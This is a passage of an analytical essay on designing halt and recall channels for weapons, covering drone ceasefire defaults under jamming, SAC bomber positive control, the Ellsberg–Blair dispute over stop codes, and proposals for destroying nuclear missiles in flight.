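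A drone can reduce its owner's worst average loss by choosing at random whether to stop. If it stops with probability p, the opponent can inflict an average loss of pF by jamming when the drone should continue, or (1 − p)M by jamming when it should halt. The two are equal when p = M/(F + M). If M is nine times F, the drone should stop 90% of the time, and the owner loses 0.9F on average whichever moment the opponent chooses, slightly less than the F at risk if the drone always stops. If F and M are equal, the drone should stop half the time, which halves the worst average loss.

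Control systems researchers have studied related games. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes one in which an attacker chooses which links within a team of drones to jam, and the attacker's gain is the operator's loss. Ugrinovskii and Langbort (2017), in *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems*, show that a jammer interfering with the link between a controller and the machine it steers does best, under some conditions, by acting at random. The controller's best response then differs from its best response to accidental losses. Their results concern steering, but the same difference separates the two border defaults.

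Randomising can also deter the raiders if jamming is risky for them, for instance because guards can locate a transmitter. Suppose the expected harm to them from each attempt is a fifth of the benefit they get from a halted drone. If the drones stop on slightly fewer than one silence in five, jamming is no longer worthwhile. The yearly loss from accidental silences then falls from 180 to about 160. However, a commander may find it hard to explain to a dead soldier's family that the drone overhead stopped because of a random number.

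Keeping the default secret helps less. Scharre warns that an enemy can exploit any behaviour it can predict, and an enemy can discover a fixed default by jamming one drone and watching it. *Control over adversarial packet-dropping communication networks revisited* (2014) considers a jammer that knows how much disruption a system's owner will tolerate before paying to fix it. Such an enemy could keep false halts just rare enough that the owner never changes the default. Secrecy also harms the owner, because its infantry needs to know whether the drones will keep covering it under jamming, and the other government in a ceasefire will want to know whether they will stop.

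### How quickly a halted force can restart

An owner can also change F and M through the system's design. A false halt does less harm if it is short. Suppose an hour without the drones harms the infantry as much as a missed halt would, which puts the threshold at 50%. If the drones could restart after six minutes, and the harm is proportional to time, F would fall to a tenth of M and the threshold to about 9%.

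After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes, American regulators introduced trading halts, usually of five minutes, for shares whose prices move too fast. Scharre reports that more than 1,000 such halts occurred on one day in August 2015. Stock exchanges can tolerate so many because each one does little harm. Defense One suggests that "human circuit breakers" could similarly stop a malfunctioning weapon.

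Short halts can provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Many investors seem to have hurried to sell before the market shut. It closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

Automatic restarts are also unsuitable for the forty drones. If the drones stop when jamming starts at 11:50 and restart after 15 minutes, they will be attacking again at 12:05, five minutes into the ceasefire. An exchange can extend a halt because its links still work, and it has a regulator above it, whereas war, as Scharre notes, has no arbiter to call "time out".

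Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a factory machine must not restart itself after an emergency stop. Somebody has to reset the button by hand, which only permits a restart, and a separate action then starts the machine. This gives people time to check that nobody is inside. The weakness is that somebody has to be at the machine, and nobody can reach a drone in flight.

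The infantry below could carry short-range transmitters to restart the drones, but an officer who distrusted the ceasefire, or an enemy who captured a transmitter, could then put the drones back into action. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) reject a similar idea for smart electricity meters, which power companies can switch off remotely. They oppose giving every household an emergency "on" switch because criminals would use it to steal electricity.

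A restart can also put a machine into the wrong mode. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, American crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and its operator switched it to "ready". The operator had forgotten, or never knew, that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, and it fired at once. Scharre reports that the missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Drones should therefore restart with their weapons still locked and need a separate order to attack.

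### How much of the force one code can stop

If all forty drones obey the same key, anyone who steals it can stop them all. Anderson and Fuloria describe a larger version of this danger, in which an attacker takes over a national control centre, orders tens of millions of electricity meters to cut the power, and changes their keys so that the utilities cannot switch it back on. Millions of homes lose power for days or weeks while electricians and untrained householders wire around the meters one by one.

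The paper discusses several ways to limit the damage. Britain had three main meter makers and six major suppliers, and if each of the 18 combinations ran different software, one flaw would affect fewer homes. A regulator could also hold a key in equipment that allowed only a few thousand changes of supplier a day. Britain's smart meter network now has a similar limit, which holds back a supplier's commands when their number passes a preset threshold.

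An owner of drones could give each group of ten its own key. A stolen key would then stop only ten drones, which cuts F to a quarter, or less if the other thirty can cover the gap. But headquarters would need four working keys at noon instead of one. If each key has an independent 10% chance of being unusable, because it has expired or its holder is dead, the chance that all forty drones receive a valid halt falls from 90% to 66%. On average, 36 drones stop under either arrangement, but a single drone that keeps attacking may wreck a ceasefire.

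A limit on the rate of halts would be worse. If the transmitter started at noon and could halt only ten drones an hour, the last ten could keep attacking until three.

Anderson and Fuloria point out that if a second supplier's key could rescue meters after a theft of the first supplier's key, a thief who stole the second key could also seize those meters. They suggest that two companies, or a company and the regulator, should have to act together. A reserve headquarters with the power to restart drones that a thief has stopped would need a similar safeguard.

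### How many people must agree

The number of people needed to halt a force can differ from the number needed to resume. American safety rules for repairing machinery let any one worker keep a machine off but require every worker's agreement to restart it. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the power switch, and nobody can turn it on until every lock has been removed. This protects a worker whose colleagues think the job is finished, but anyone who goes home without unlocking keeps the machine idle. The employer may remove that lock only after confirming that its owner has left and trying to contact them.

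Suppose three officers hold authority over the forty drones. During the war, each has a 1% chance of ordering a halt wrongly, because of a bribe or a forged document. When the owner needs a real halt, each has a 10% chance of being unreachable.

| Officers needed to halt | Chance of a false halt | Chance of a missed halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

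This is the same trade-off as k-of-n voting among radio paths. If the owner needs one real halt during the war, letting any one officer halt the drones is better when M is more than about 1.1 times F. This rule also helps against plotters who have seized the headquarters, since one loyal officer elsewhere with a working transmitter can still stop the drones.

The number of officers needed to resume affects how long a false halt lasts. If all three must agree, there is a 27% chance that at least one is out of reach, which would delay resuming, and a bribed officer can order a halt and then refuse to end it. If any two can resume, the loyal officers can overrule the bribed one, who could still order another halt the next minute. The owner therefore also needs a way to cancel an officer's key. That power must not belong to one person, because a plotter could use it to lock out the loyal officers.

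### Objections to weighing the costs

Critics can object that nobody knows s, F or M in advance, and Iran's experience supports them. Its military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner leaving Tehran for a target as low. After the shootdown it repeated the assessment and reached the same conclusion, according to Global Affairs Canada.

Rough figures may still be enough. Hamm (2015), in *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities*, a study of antibiotics for sore throats, notes that a doctor can act on a rough probability unless it is near the threshold. If an owner is confident that s is below 2%, and the threshold is somewhere between 10% and 50%, the drones should continue. But as Hamm's title indicates, the threshold that people report also depends on whether the question stresses benefit or harm. Officers thinking about the infantry that a halt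 would expose may choose a different default from officers thinking about the ceasefire it would save.

Others may object that a lawful order to stop should never be weighed against military advantage. A soldier who hears a ceasefire order must obey it, however good the target. The threshold rule is compatible with this, because it applies only to a drone that has received no order. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also treat notice as important, requiring the parties to an armistice to notify their troops officially and in good time. But an owner who chooses a default knows that some lawful orders will not arrive, and the choice determines how often the drones will keep attacking when that happens. The owner therefore weighs those orders against military advantage before anyone gives them.

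Someone who believes a halt must take effect whatever the consequences is treating M as infinite. The threshold is then zero, so the drones must stop at every silence, even one the enemy caused. That may be acceptable for weapons the force can do without.

An owner can also set a firm limit instead of putting a price on missed halts, for example that no drone may attack more than 30 minutes after an order to stop. It can then choose the cheapest design that meets the limit. If all signals were blocked, only a design whose attack permissions expire within 30 minutes would meet it.

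## Nuclear bombers and missiles: recall codes and destruction in flight

The American political scientist Peter Feaver described the two firm limits on a nuclear force as the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the lawful authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. A missile that stays in its silo after a valid order breaks the first rule, and a bomb that a thief sets off breaks the second. A halt channel does not fit neatly under either rule. If a president orders an attack and learns ten minutes later that the warning was false, a lock against unauthorised use does not help, because the launch was authorised. Any device that could stop the weapons would also give an enemy another possible way to block a valid attack.

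American practice has leaned towards "always". Blair, the former launch officer who reported the eight-zero codes, writes in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the command system's designers meant it to "speedily enable, not block" an attack that the president orders. Yet the system the United States built for its bombers is the clearest military example of run on permission.

### Flying to a point and turning back

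Under a procedure that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) called "positive control", its bombers would take off with their nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, fly to an assigned point outside Soviet territory and circle there. They would fly on to their targets only if they received a valid "go" order, and would otherwise return home. *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, reports that President Eisenhower approved the procedure in 1958 (Burr, 2001).

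The Air Force also called positive control "Fail Safe", and the name is correct in the engineering sense up to the control point. If a transmitter or receiver failed, or headquarters reached no decision, the bomber would return to base. The term "positive control" is more confusing. A policy paper from Princeton University (2024) uses it for a president's ability to order a nuclear attack reliably, and "negative control" for the prevention of unauthorised use. SAC's positive control mostly served to prevent unauthorised use.

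The procedure let SAC act on a warning it did not trust. In 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff told the other service chiefs that early-warning radars would produce false targets, and that missiles launched on a false alarm "could not be turned back". His memorandum (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*) recommends launching the bombers instead, which would get part of the force off the ground without "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. He understated the risk. SAC later kept armed B-52s in the air as a routine, and two of them crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive debris.

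An enemy could in principle have exploited the default by blocking the go order until the bombers ran low on fuel and returned without attacking. Any design that needs permission to proceed risks this kind of false halt. SAC's precautions included an airborne command post, which flew from February 1961 and could take over if a nuclear strike destroyed headquarters.

SAC also tested the link constantly. In a trial in late 1958, according to Burr (2010), crews received frequent radio messages marked "no answer required", while a different version of the same message would have committed them to combat. Crews could therefore check that their receivers worked without sending a transmission that might reveal their position. The owner of the forty drones could use this method, although headquarters would not learn which drones had a fault. The weakness was that routine messages and an order to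 start a nuclear war were similar in form and used the same channel. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel, an attack order transmitted by mistake sends American bombers to Moscow.

According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews always set out towards the control point without knowing whether the mission was a test or real. Every drill therefore also gave them practice in the default action, turning back.

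Still, the default relied on crews obeying a rule. According to a former pilot whom Burr quotes, no electronic lock on the B-52 stopped its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, described a worse case in theAnalysis.news' *Once Fired, There's No Calling a Nuke Back* (2018). At Kunsan in South Korea he met a major in charge of ten aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major's orders forbade him to launch on positive control because the base was too close to enemy territory, but he said he would do it anyway if he thought his aircraft were in danger. The aircraft would circle at a rendezvous, often out of radio contact within minutes. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if no order came. "Oh, I think they'd come back," the major said. "Most of them." He added that if one pilot went on to attack, the others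 might as well follow.

### Past the control point

Once a bomber had its go order, it needed no further permission and would not turn back if it heard nothing more. Some bombers would still have had up to 12 hours to fly. Two well-informed people disagree about whether the president could have stopped them in that time.

Ellsberg says the president could not recall bombers once he had sent them to attack. He learned from SAC and from commanders in the Pacific that nobody could send an authenticated stop order, and that crews had instructions to disregard any unauthenticated order to stand down. Officers told him there was no stop code because the Soviets might discover it and turn the whole force back. Some Air Force officers said the real concern was that the president might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender while the bombers were on their way.

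Bruce Blair disagreed. He told The Diplomat that termination codes existed "for much of the sixties and beyond" and could recall bombers that had passed the control point. He said he used to check these codes, along with the launch codes, at crew changeovers. He acknowledged that Ellsberg might be right about the late 1950s.

Blair's personal evidence is narrower than his claim. He served in a missile launch centre in the early 1970s, so he could vouch for the codes used there at that time. A termination code in a launch centre could call off missiles still in their silos, but it does not prove that bomber crews carried a matching code, let alone a decade earlier. Ellsberg's inquiries date from around 1960. Both accounts can be true if SAC introduced a stop code between his inquiries and Blair's service. They conflict most over 1964, when Ellsberg saw the film *Dr. Strangelove* and recognised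 as accurate its portrayal of a president with no way to send a stop order.

A now-public checklist that a SAC wing in Kansas used in September 1964 lists the coded "Red Dot" messages for nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019), as reproduced in the forum post *Soviet invasion nuclear targets thread*. The first three messages sent successively larger parts of the bomber force to their control points. Red Dot 4 released the bombers to their targets and launched the missiles. Red Dot 7 was titled "Strike Execution Big Jump", and the Archive thinks it "may have been a terminate order", which would support Blair. But the title does not sound like an order to stop, and the Archive gives no reason for its suggestion.

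Red Dot 4 could presumably also have gone out at the start of a surprise attack. The bombers would then have flown straight past their control points without needing further permission.

| Stage | What silence causes | How the owner can stop the weapon | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber before its go order | It flies home | By not sending the order | A false halt |
| Bomber after its go order, by Ellsberg's account | It attacks | No means | Nothing |
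| Bomber after its go order, by Blair's account | It attacks | By sending a valid termination code | Nothing, unless it wants a missed halt |
| Ballistic missile after launch | It strikes | No means | Nothing |

The instruction to disregard unauthenticated orders has different effects in the two middle rows. If a stop code existed, the instruction made the crews fail-secure receivers who would obey only their own commanders, but without a code it made them impossible to recall.

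The fear of theft that Ellsberg reports was reasonable given the technology. A crew that checks orders against a code card has to carry the card, so every cockpit would have held the stop code for the whole force. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC kept 65 B-52s in the air at a time, and one defector or wreck could have given the Soviets the code. Separate codes for each squadron would have limited the loss. A modern designer could go further with digital signatures, which cryptographers developed in the 1970s. The receiver then holds only what it needs to check an order, so someone who takes it apart cannot forge one.

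Better codes do not address the second reason, which is that the officers Ellsberg quotes wanted to keep the president from using his lawful authority to halt an attack. Ellsberg's account suggests that some of the people who ran the force regarded a president who changed his mind much as they regarded a Soviet spy with a stolen code. He bases this on conversations, not a document, and other officers may have thought differently.

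### Missiles that nobody can recall

Strategic Air Command took its bombers off day-to-day alert on 28 September 1991 (Strategic Air Command, 1991). Since then, the American nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes have been ballistic missiles, which cannot wait at a control point after launch.

According to Burr, a planning board of the National Security Council thought it "questionable" in 1960 whether the United States could launch "irrecallable" missiles on a radar warning alone, and wanted proof of actual explosions first. A witness recalled that Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, furiously told a general that the country would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles. The nuclear war plan nevertheless included a launch-on-warning option from 1979. Around that time, somebody loaded a training tape into a warning computer, which then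 showed a full Soviet attack. The national security adviser was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false.

Test missiles carry a flight termination system, which operational missiles lack. According to Frankel, a safety officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, during its third test. *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*, in The National Interest, describes how the Navy has since looked for a way to let such missiles end their own test flights. This is difficult partly because a missile launched under water gets no satellite navigation signal until it breaks the surface.

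An autonomous system of this kind would not help with a mistaken launch, because it destroys only missiles that leave their planned path. A missile that a crew fires without permission, or that a president fires on a false alarm, follows its planned path, so only an order from outside can stop it.

The Air Force rejected a destruct order for operational missiles for the same reason officers gave Ellsberg about the bombers. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let informed agents "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his words from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*. Schlosser himself adds that SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. Ellsberg confirmed in 2018 that operational missiles had no such mechanism.

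Power is right that without a halt channel, an enemy has nothing to forge or steal and cannot cause this kind of false halt. But the owner also cannot stop a weapon launched by mistake, so every such launch is a missed halt.

### The duty to render a weapon harmless

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Under its second article, each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon is involved must "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that the agreement made it an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent accidental nuclear war.

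Neither the article nor Smith's comment makes clear whether a country must build a device for the purpose. A lawyer could argue that "every effort" covers only the means a country has when the accident happens, which for a missile in flight would be a telephone call. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, took the broader view and thought it remarkable that, after two decades, the American government had deployed nothing that could fulfil the promise.

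He also looked for evidence that officials had studied the idea. He found none in the archives of the Air Force and of contractors including RAND, or in conversations with Pentagon programme managers and former high officials, including McNamara. He could have missed a secret study, but people who would have known of one did not point him to it. The idea was not new, since the physicist Richard Garwin had discussed destroying missiles after launch in a 1979 journal article.

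### Frankel's destruct order

In his 1990 article Frankel set out a complete system, from the detection of a launch to the destruction of the warhead.

Sensors at the silos or radar near the missile fields would report a launch, and the satellites used to detect Soviet missiles would also detect the hot exhaust of American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to report its launch by satellite. The transmitter could delay its signal to avoid revealing where the missile came from.

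Only the people entitled to order a launch could order destruction in flight. If the president had delegated launch authority to a general, the power to destroy would pass to the same level. Below that level, different people would handle launching and destroying. The rule on delegation matters because presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did delegate launch authority in case an attack destroyed Washington, as Blair told The Diplomat.

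Two or three relay satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above the same spot on the equator, would cover most missile paths. Frankel calculated that each satellite would need about 12 watts of transmitter power. He assumed 50 different 32-bit codes, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 bits. The broadcast would last ten minutes, with the transmitter on for only a tenth of that time, so it would send 160 bits per second. At that low rate, the receiver can use a very narrow bandwidth and so picks up little noise. He also assumed a simple antenna on the warhead that works in all directions, and a signal 100 times stronger than the receiver's noise to allow for losses.

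Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest way to halt a missile in flight, but the target country would still see a warhead coming and might launch its own missiles. The owner therefore has to convince its opponent that the halt has worked. It would normally have to destroy the missile high above the Earth, because finding out what had been launched and deciding what to do could easily take longer than the few minutes in which the engines burn. Frankel considered an ordinary explosive charge, which the other side's radar could observe but its operators might suspect of being a sham, and a very small nuclear explosion, whose X-rays would prove that the destruction was real. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, an obvious drawback that he does not address. A cruise missile could instead turn towards an empty ocean, climb and switch on a beacon.

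Each destruct code would be a random number that matched a number stored in the missile. An enemy who intercepted one would learn nothing about any other. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even if a missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing right.

Missiles would need new codes from time to time, and the control centre would need copies. Frankel proposed protecting the new codes in transmission with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold and use once. The missile base compares the new code with the key bit by bit, writing 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ. If the code is 0110 and the key is 1101, it sends 0100. The control centre compares 0100 with the key in the same way and gets 0110 back. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, because every possible code is equally consistent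 with 0100.

To guard against spies, the owner would keep the codes at several hardened sites, each holding only some of them. It could also split each code by secret sharing, so that no single site held a complete code.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had told Frankel that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk", but storing the codes in vaults could not guarantee that. Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver, with no way to switch it back on by radio. The receiver would stay on in peace and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on nuclear war, the control centre would send the disable code, after which a stolen destruct code would be useless.

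### How the proposal holds up

A destruct order has a major advantage over the noon ceasefire order to the drones, because the target country wants the order to arrive. That country has no soldiers in a trench running a jammer to protect themselves, and for most of the flight the missile is far above anyone's transmitters. The conditions that made it unwise to rely on the enemy's cooperation at the front are therefore largely absent.

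That is fortunate, because Frankel's figure of 12 watts allows for noise in the receiver but not for jamming. By the same calculation, the signal from a transmitter of about one watt, 1,000 kilometres from the warhead and on the right frequency, would arrive as strongly as the satellite's signal and ruin the message. A third country that wanted the missile to land could jam the message this way if it knew the frequency, which Frankel proposed to keep secret and change. To resist such jamming, the missile's owner could spread the signal over a wide band, as a drone's headquarters can.

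Silence also means something different for these missiles than for the drones. An owner is most likely to want a missile back after an accident or a false alarm, when nobody has attacked and the owner's communications are intact. If headquarters is silent because nuclear weapons destroyed it, the owner would presumably want the missiles to continue. A receiver that lets the missile continue when no signal arrives would therefore usually do what the owner wanted.

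The limit on attempts is less well judged, because someone trying to prevent the halt could use up the attempts by sending wrong codes. Frankel could have left the limit out, since a receiver that takes in 160 bits a second can test only five 32-bit codes a second. That is about 6,000 in a 20-minute flight, which gives a guesser roughly one chance in 700,000. Codes of 128 bits would make even that chance negligible, but sending them in the same time would take about 48 watts instead of 12.

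The disable code is harder to defend because it removes the ability to halt the missiles at the start of a war, when leaders may most need it. If the other side offered to surrender while the missiles were in the air, the president could no longer stop them, an outcome the officers Ellsberg described would have welcomed. Frankel did not recommend sending the code after a launch on warning, because the receiver is kept on only so that a mistake can be corrected. The missiles would then remain exposed to any stolen destruct code for about 20 minutes, and the conflict between false and missed halts would return in full.

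Plotters who wanted to launch without authority could also steal the disable code and send it first, so that the lawful government could not destroy the missiles. Frankel suggested keeping disable codes higher in the chain of command than launch codes, which protects against a rogue general but not against a coup at the top. An enemy who held stolen destruct codes would instead try to block the disable code. For a missile in a silo, the owner can send the disable code by cable before launch. A submarine at sea would have to receive it by radio, or its crew would have to hold a copy, in which case a rogue crew could defeat the halt. Such a crew could also remove the transmitter that announces a cruise missile's launch.

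Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were "implacably opposed" to permissive action links, the coded locks that their missiles then lacked. They were also uneasy about destruct receivers because these would add complexity and reduce reliability. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the receivers, because a lock could stop a captain from firing, while a destruct order would take effect only after he had done his duty and launched.

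The risk of accidentally destroying a missile in flight could be small. If the United States fired all of its roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, and unwanted destruct commands occurred at the FAA's old limit of one in 10 million flights, it would lose a warhead this way about once in 5,600 such wars. But nobody could demonstrate so low a rate by testing, and the calculation covers only accidents. Stolen codes could disable hundreds of missiles at once.

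### Gambling with missiles that can come back

Another objection is that a leader with recallable missiles might launch them as a bluff. Frankel mentions the danger that presidents could "play chicken" but replies that forty years of nuclear history gave little reason to think this was realistic.

The history of the bombers gives more reason for concern, because leaders did use these weapons as signals when they could call them back. In the war plans that the National Security Archive describes, bombers might circle at their control points so that Soviet leaders would see them and back down. Time reported that the United States had put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 to reinforce its diplomacy. According to Burr, General Power also believed that keeping armed bombers airborne strengthened the country's position.

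A missile in flight would be a far more dangerous signal than a bomber at its control point. The bomber is still outside Soviet territory and will turn back if it receives no further orders, whereas the missile will continue to its target city unless it receives a command to self-destruct. The target country would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether to believe a promise to destroy the missile.

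Frankel thought that his system might make launch on warning a better deterrent, because an enemy would find it more credible that a president would launch some missiles at once if he could use their flight time to check the warning. But a president who relied on that time might also launch on weaker evidence. As an invented example, suppose he would launch on one false alarm in a thousand without a destruct order and on one in fifty with it. To keep the risk from false alarms from rising, the order would have to work, and the other side would have to hold its fire, in at least 95% of those launches. An owner who adds a halt channel should expect people to use the weapon differently once they have it.

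### Later proposals

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the idea of a destruct-after-launch mechanism more fully in a 2003 report on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private group, paid for the report, so it was not the official study that Frankel had looked for. Its lead author presented the results to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences a year later. The slides in Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, show that RAND compared ten options, from moving American submarines away from Russia to building limited missile defences. The destruct-after-launch mechanism was the ninth. The plan called for consultations first and then a system to destroy missiles in mid-course, within five to seven years. The United States did not build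 the system.

The newest detailed proposal is a 2024 article by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who heads a technology company. They call for a one-way radio link in Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III. The president could use it to destroy a missile during its ascent, send it into space or disarm the warhead. Engineers would load the codes just before launch, so that an enemy who knew the design would not know the codes.

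Allen and Levin describe the time available in more detail than Frankel did. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia. Radio can reach it during the five minutes or so that its engines burn and the 20 to 25 minutes that it then coasts. During re-entry, a layer of hot, electrically charged gas forms around the warhead and blocks all signals until a few seconds before detonation. Allen and Levin say that an order could still work in those last seconds. At the 50 bits a second they consider sufficient, one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would arrive in under a second, but an authenticated message of 200 bits would take four seconds, which may be longer than the warhead has left.

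Allen and Levin blame the lack of a recall on two generations of officials who underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile's hardware and software. Their argument answers the fear that the Soviets would break the code, since the cryptography in their proposal is much stronger than anything General Power knew. But Power was worried about agents with inside knowledge, and a spy who copies the key defeats a strong cipher as easily as a weak one. Frankel's divided codes and scattered vaults address that threat more directly, though Allen and Levin do not take them up. The Air Force does not appear to have adopted their proposal for Sentinel.
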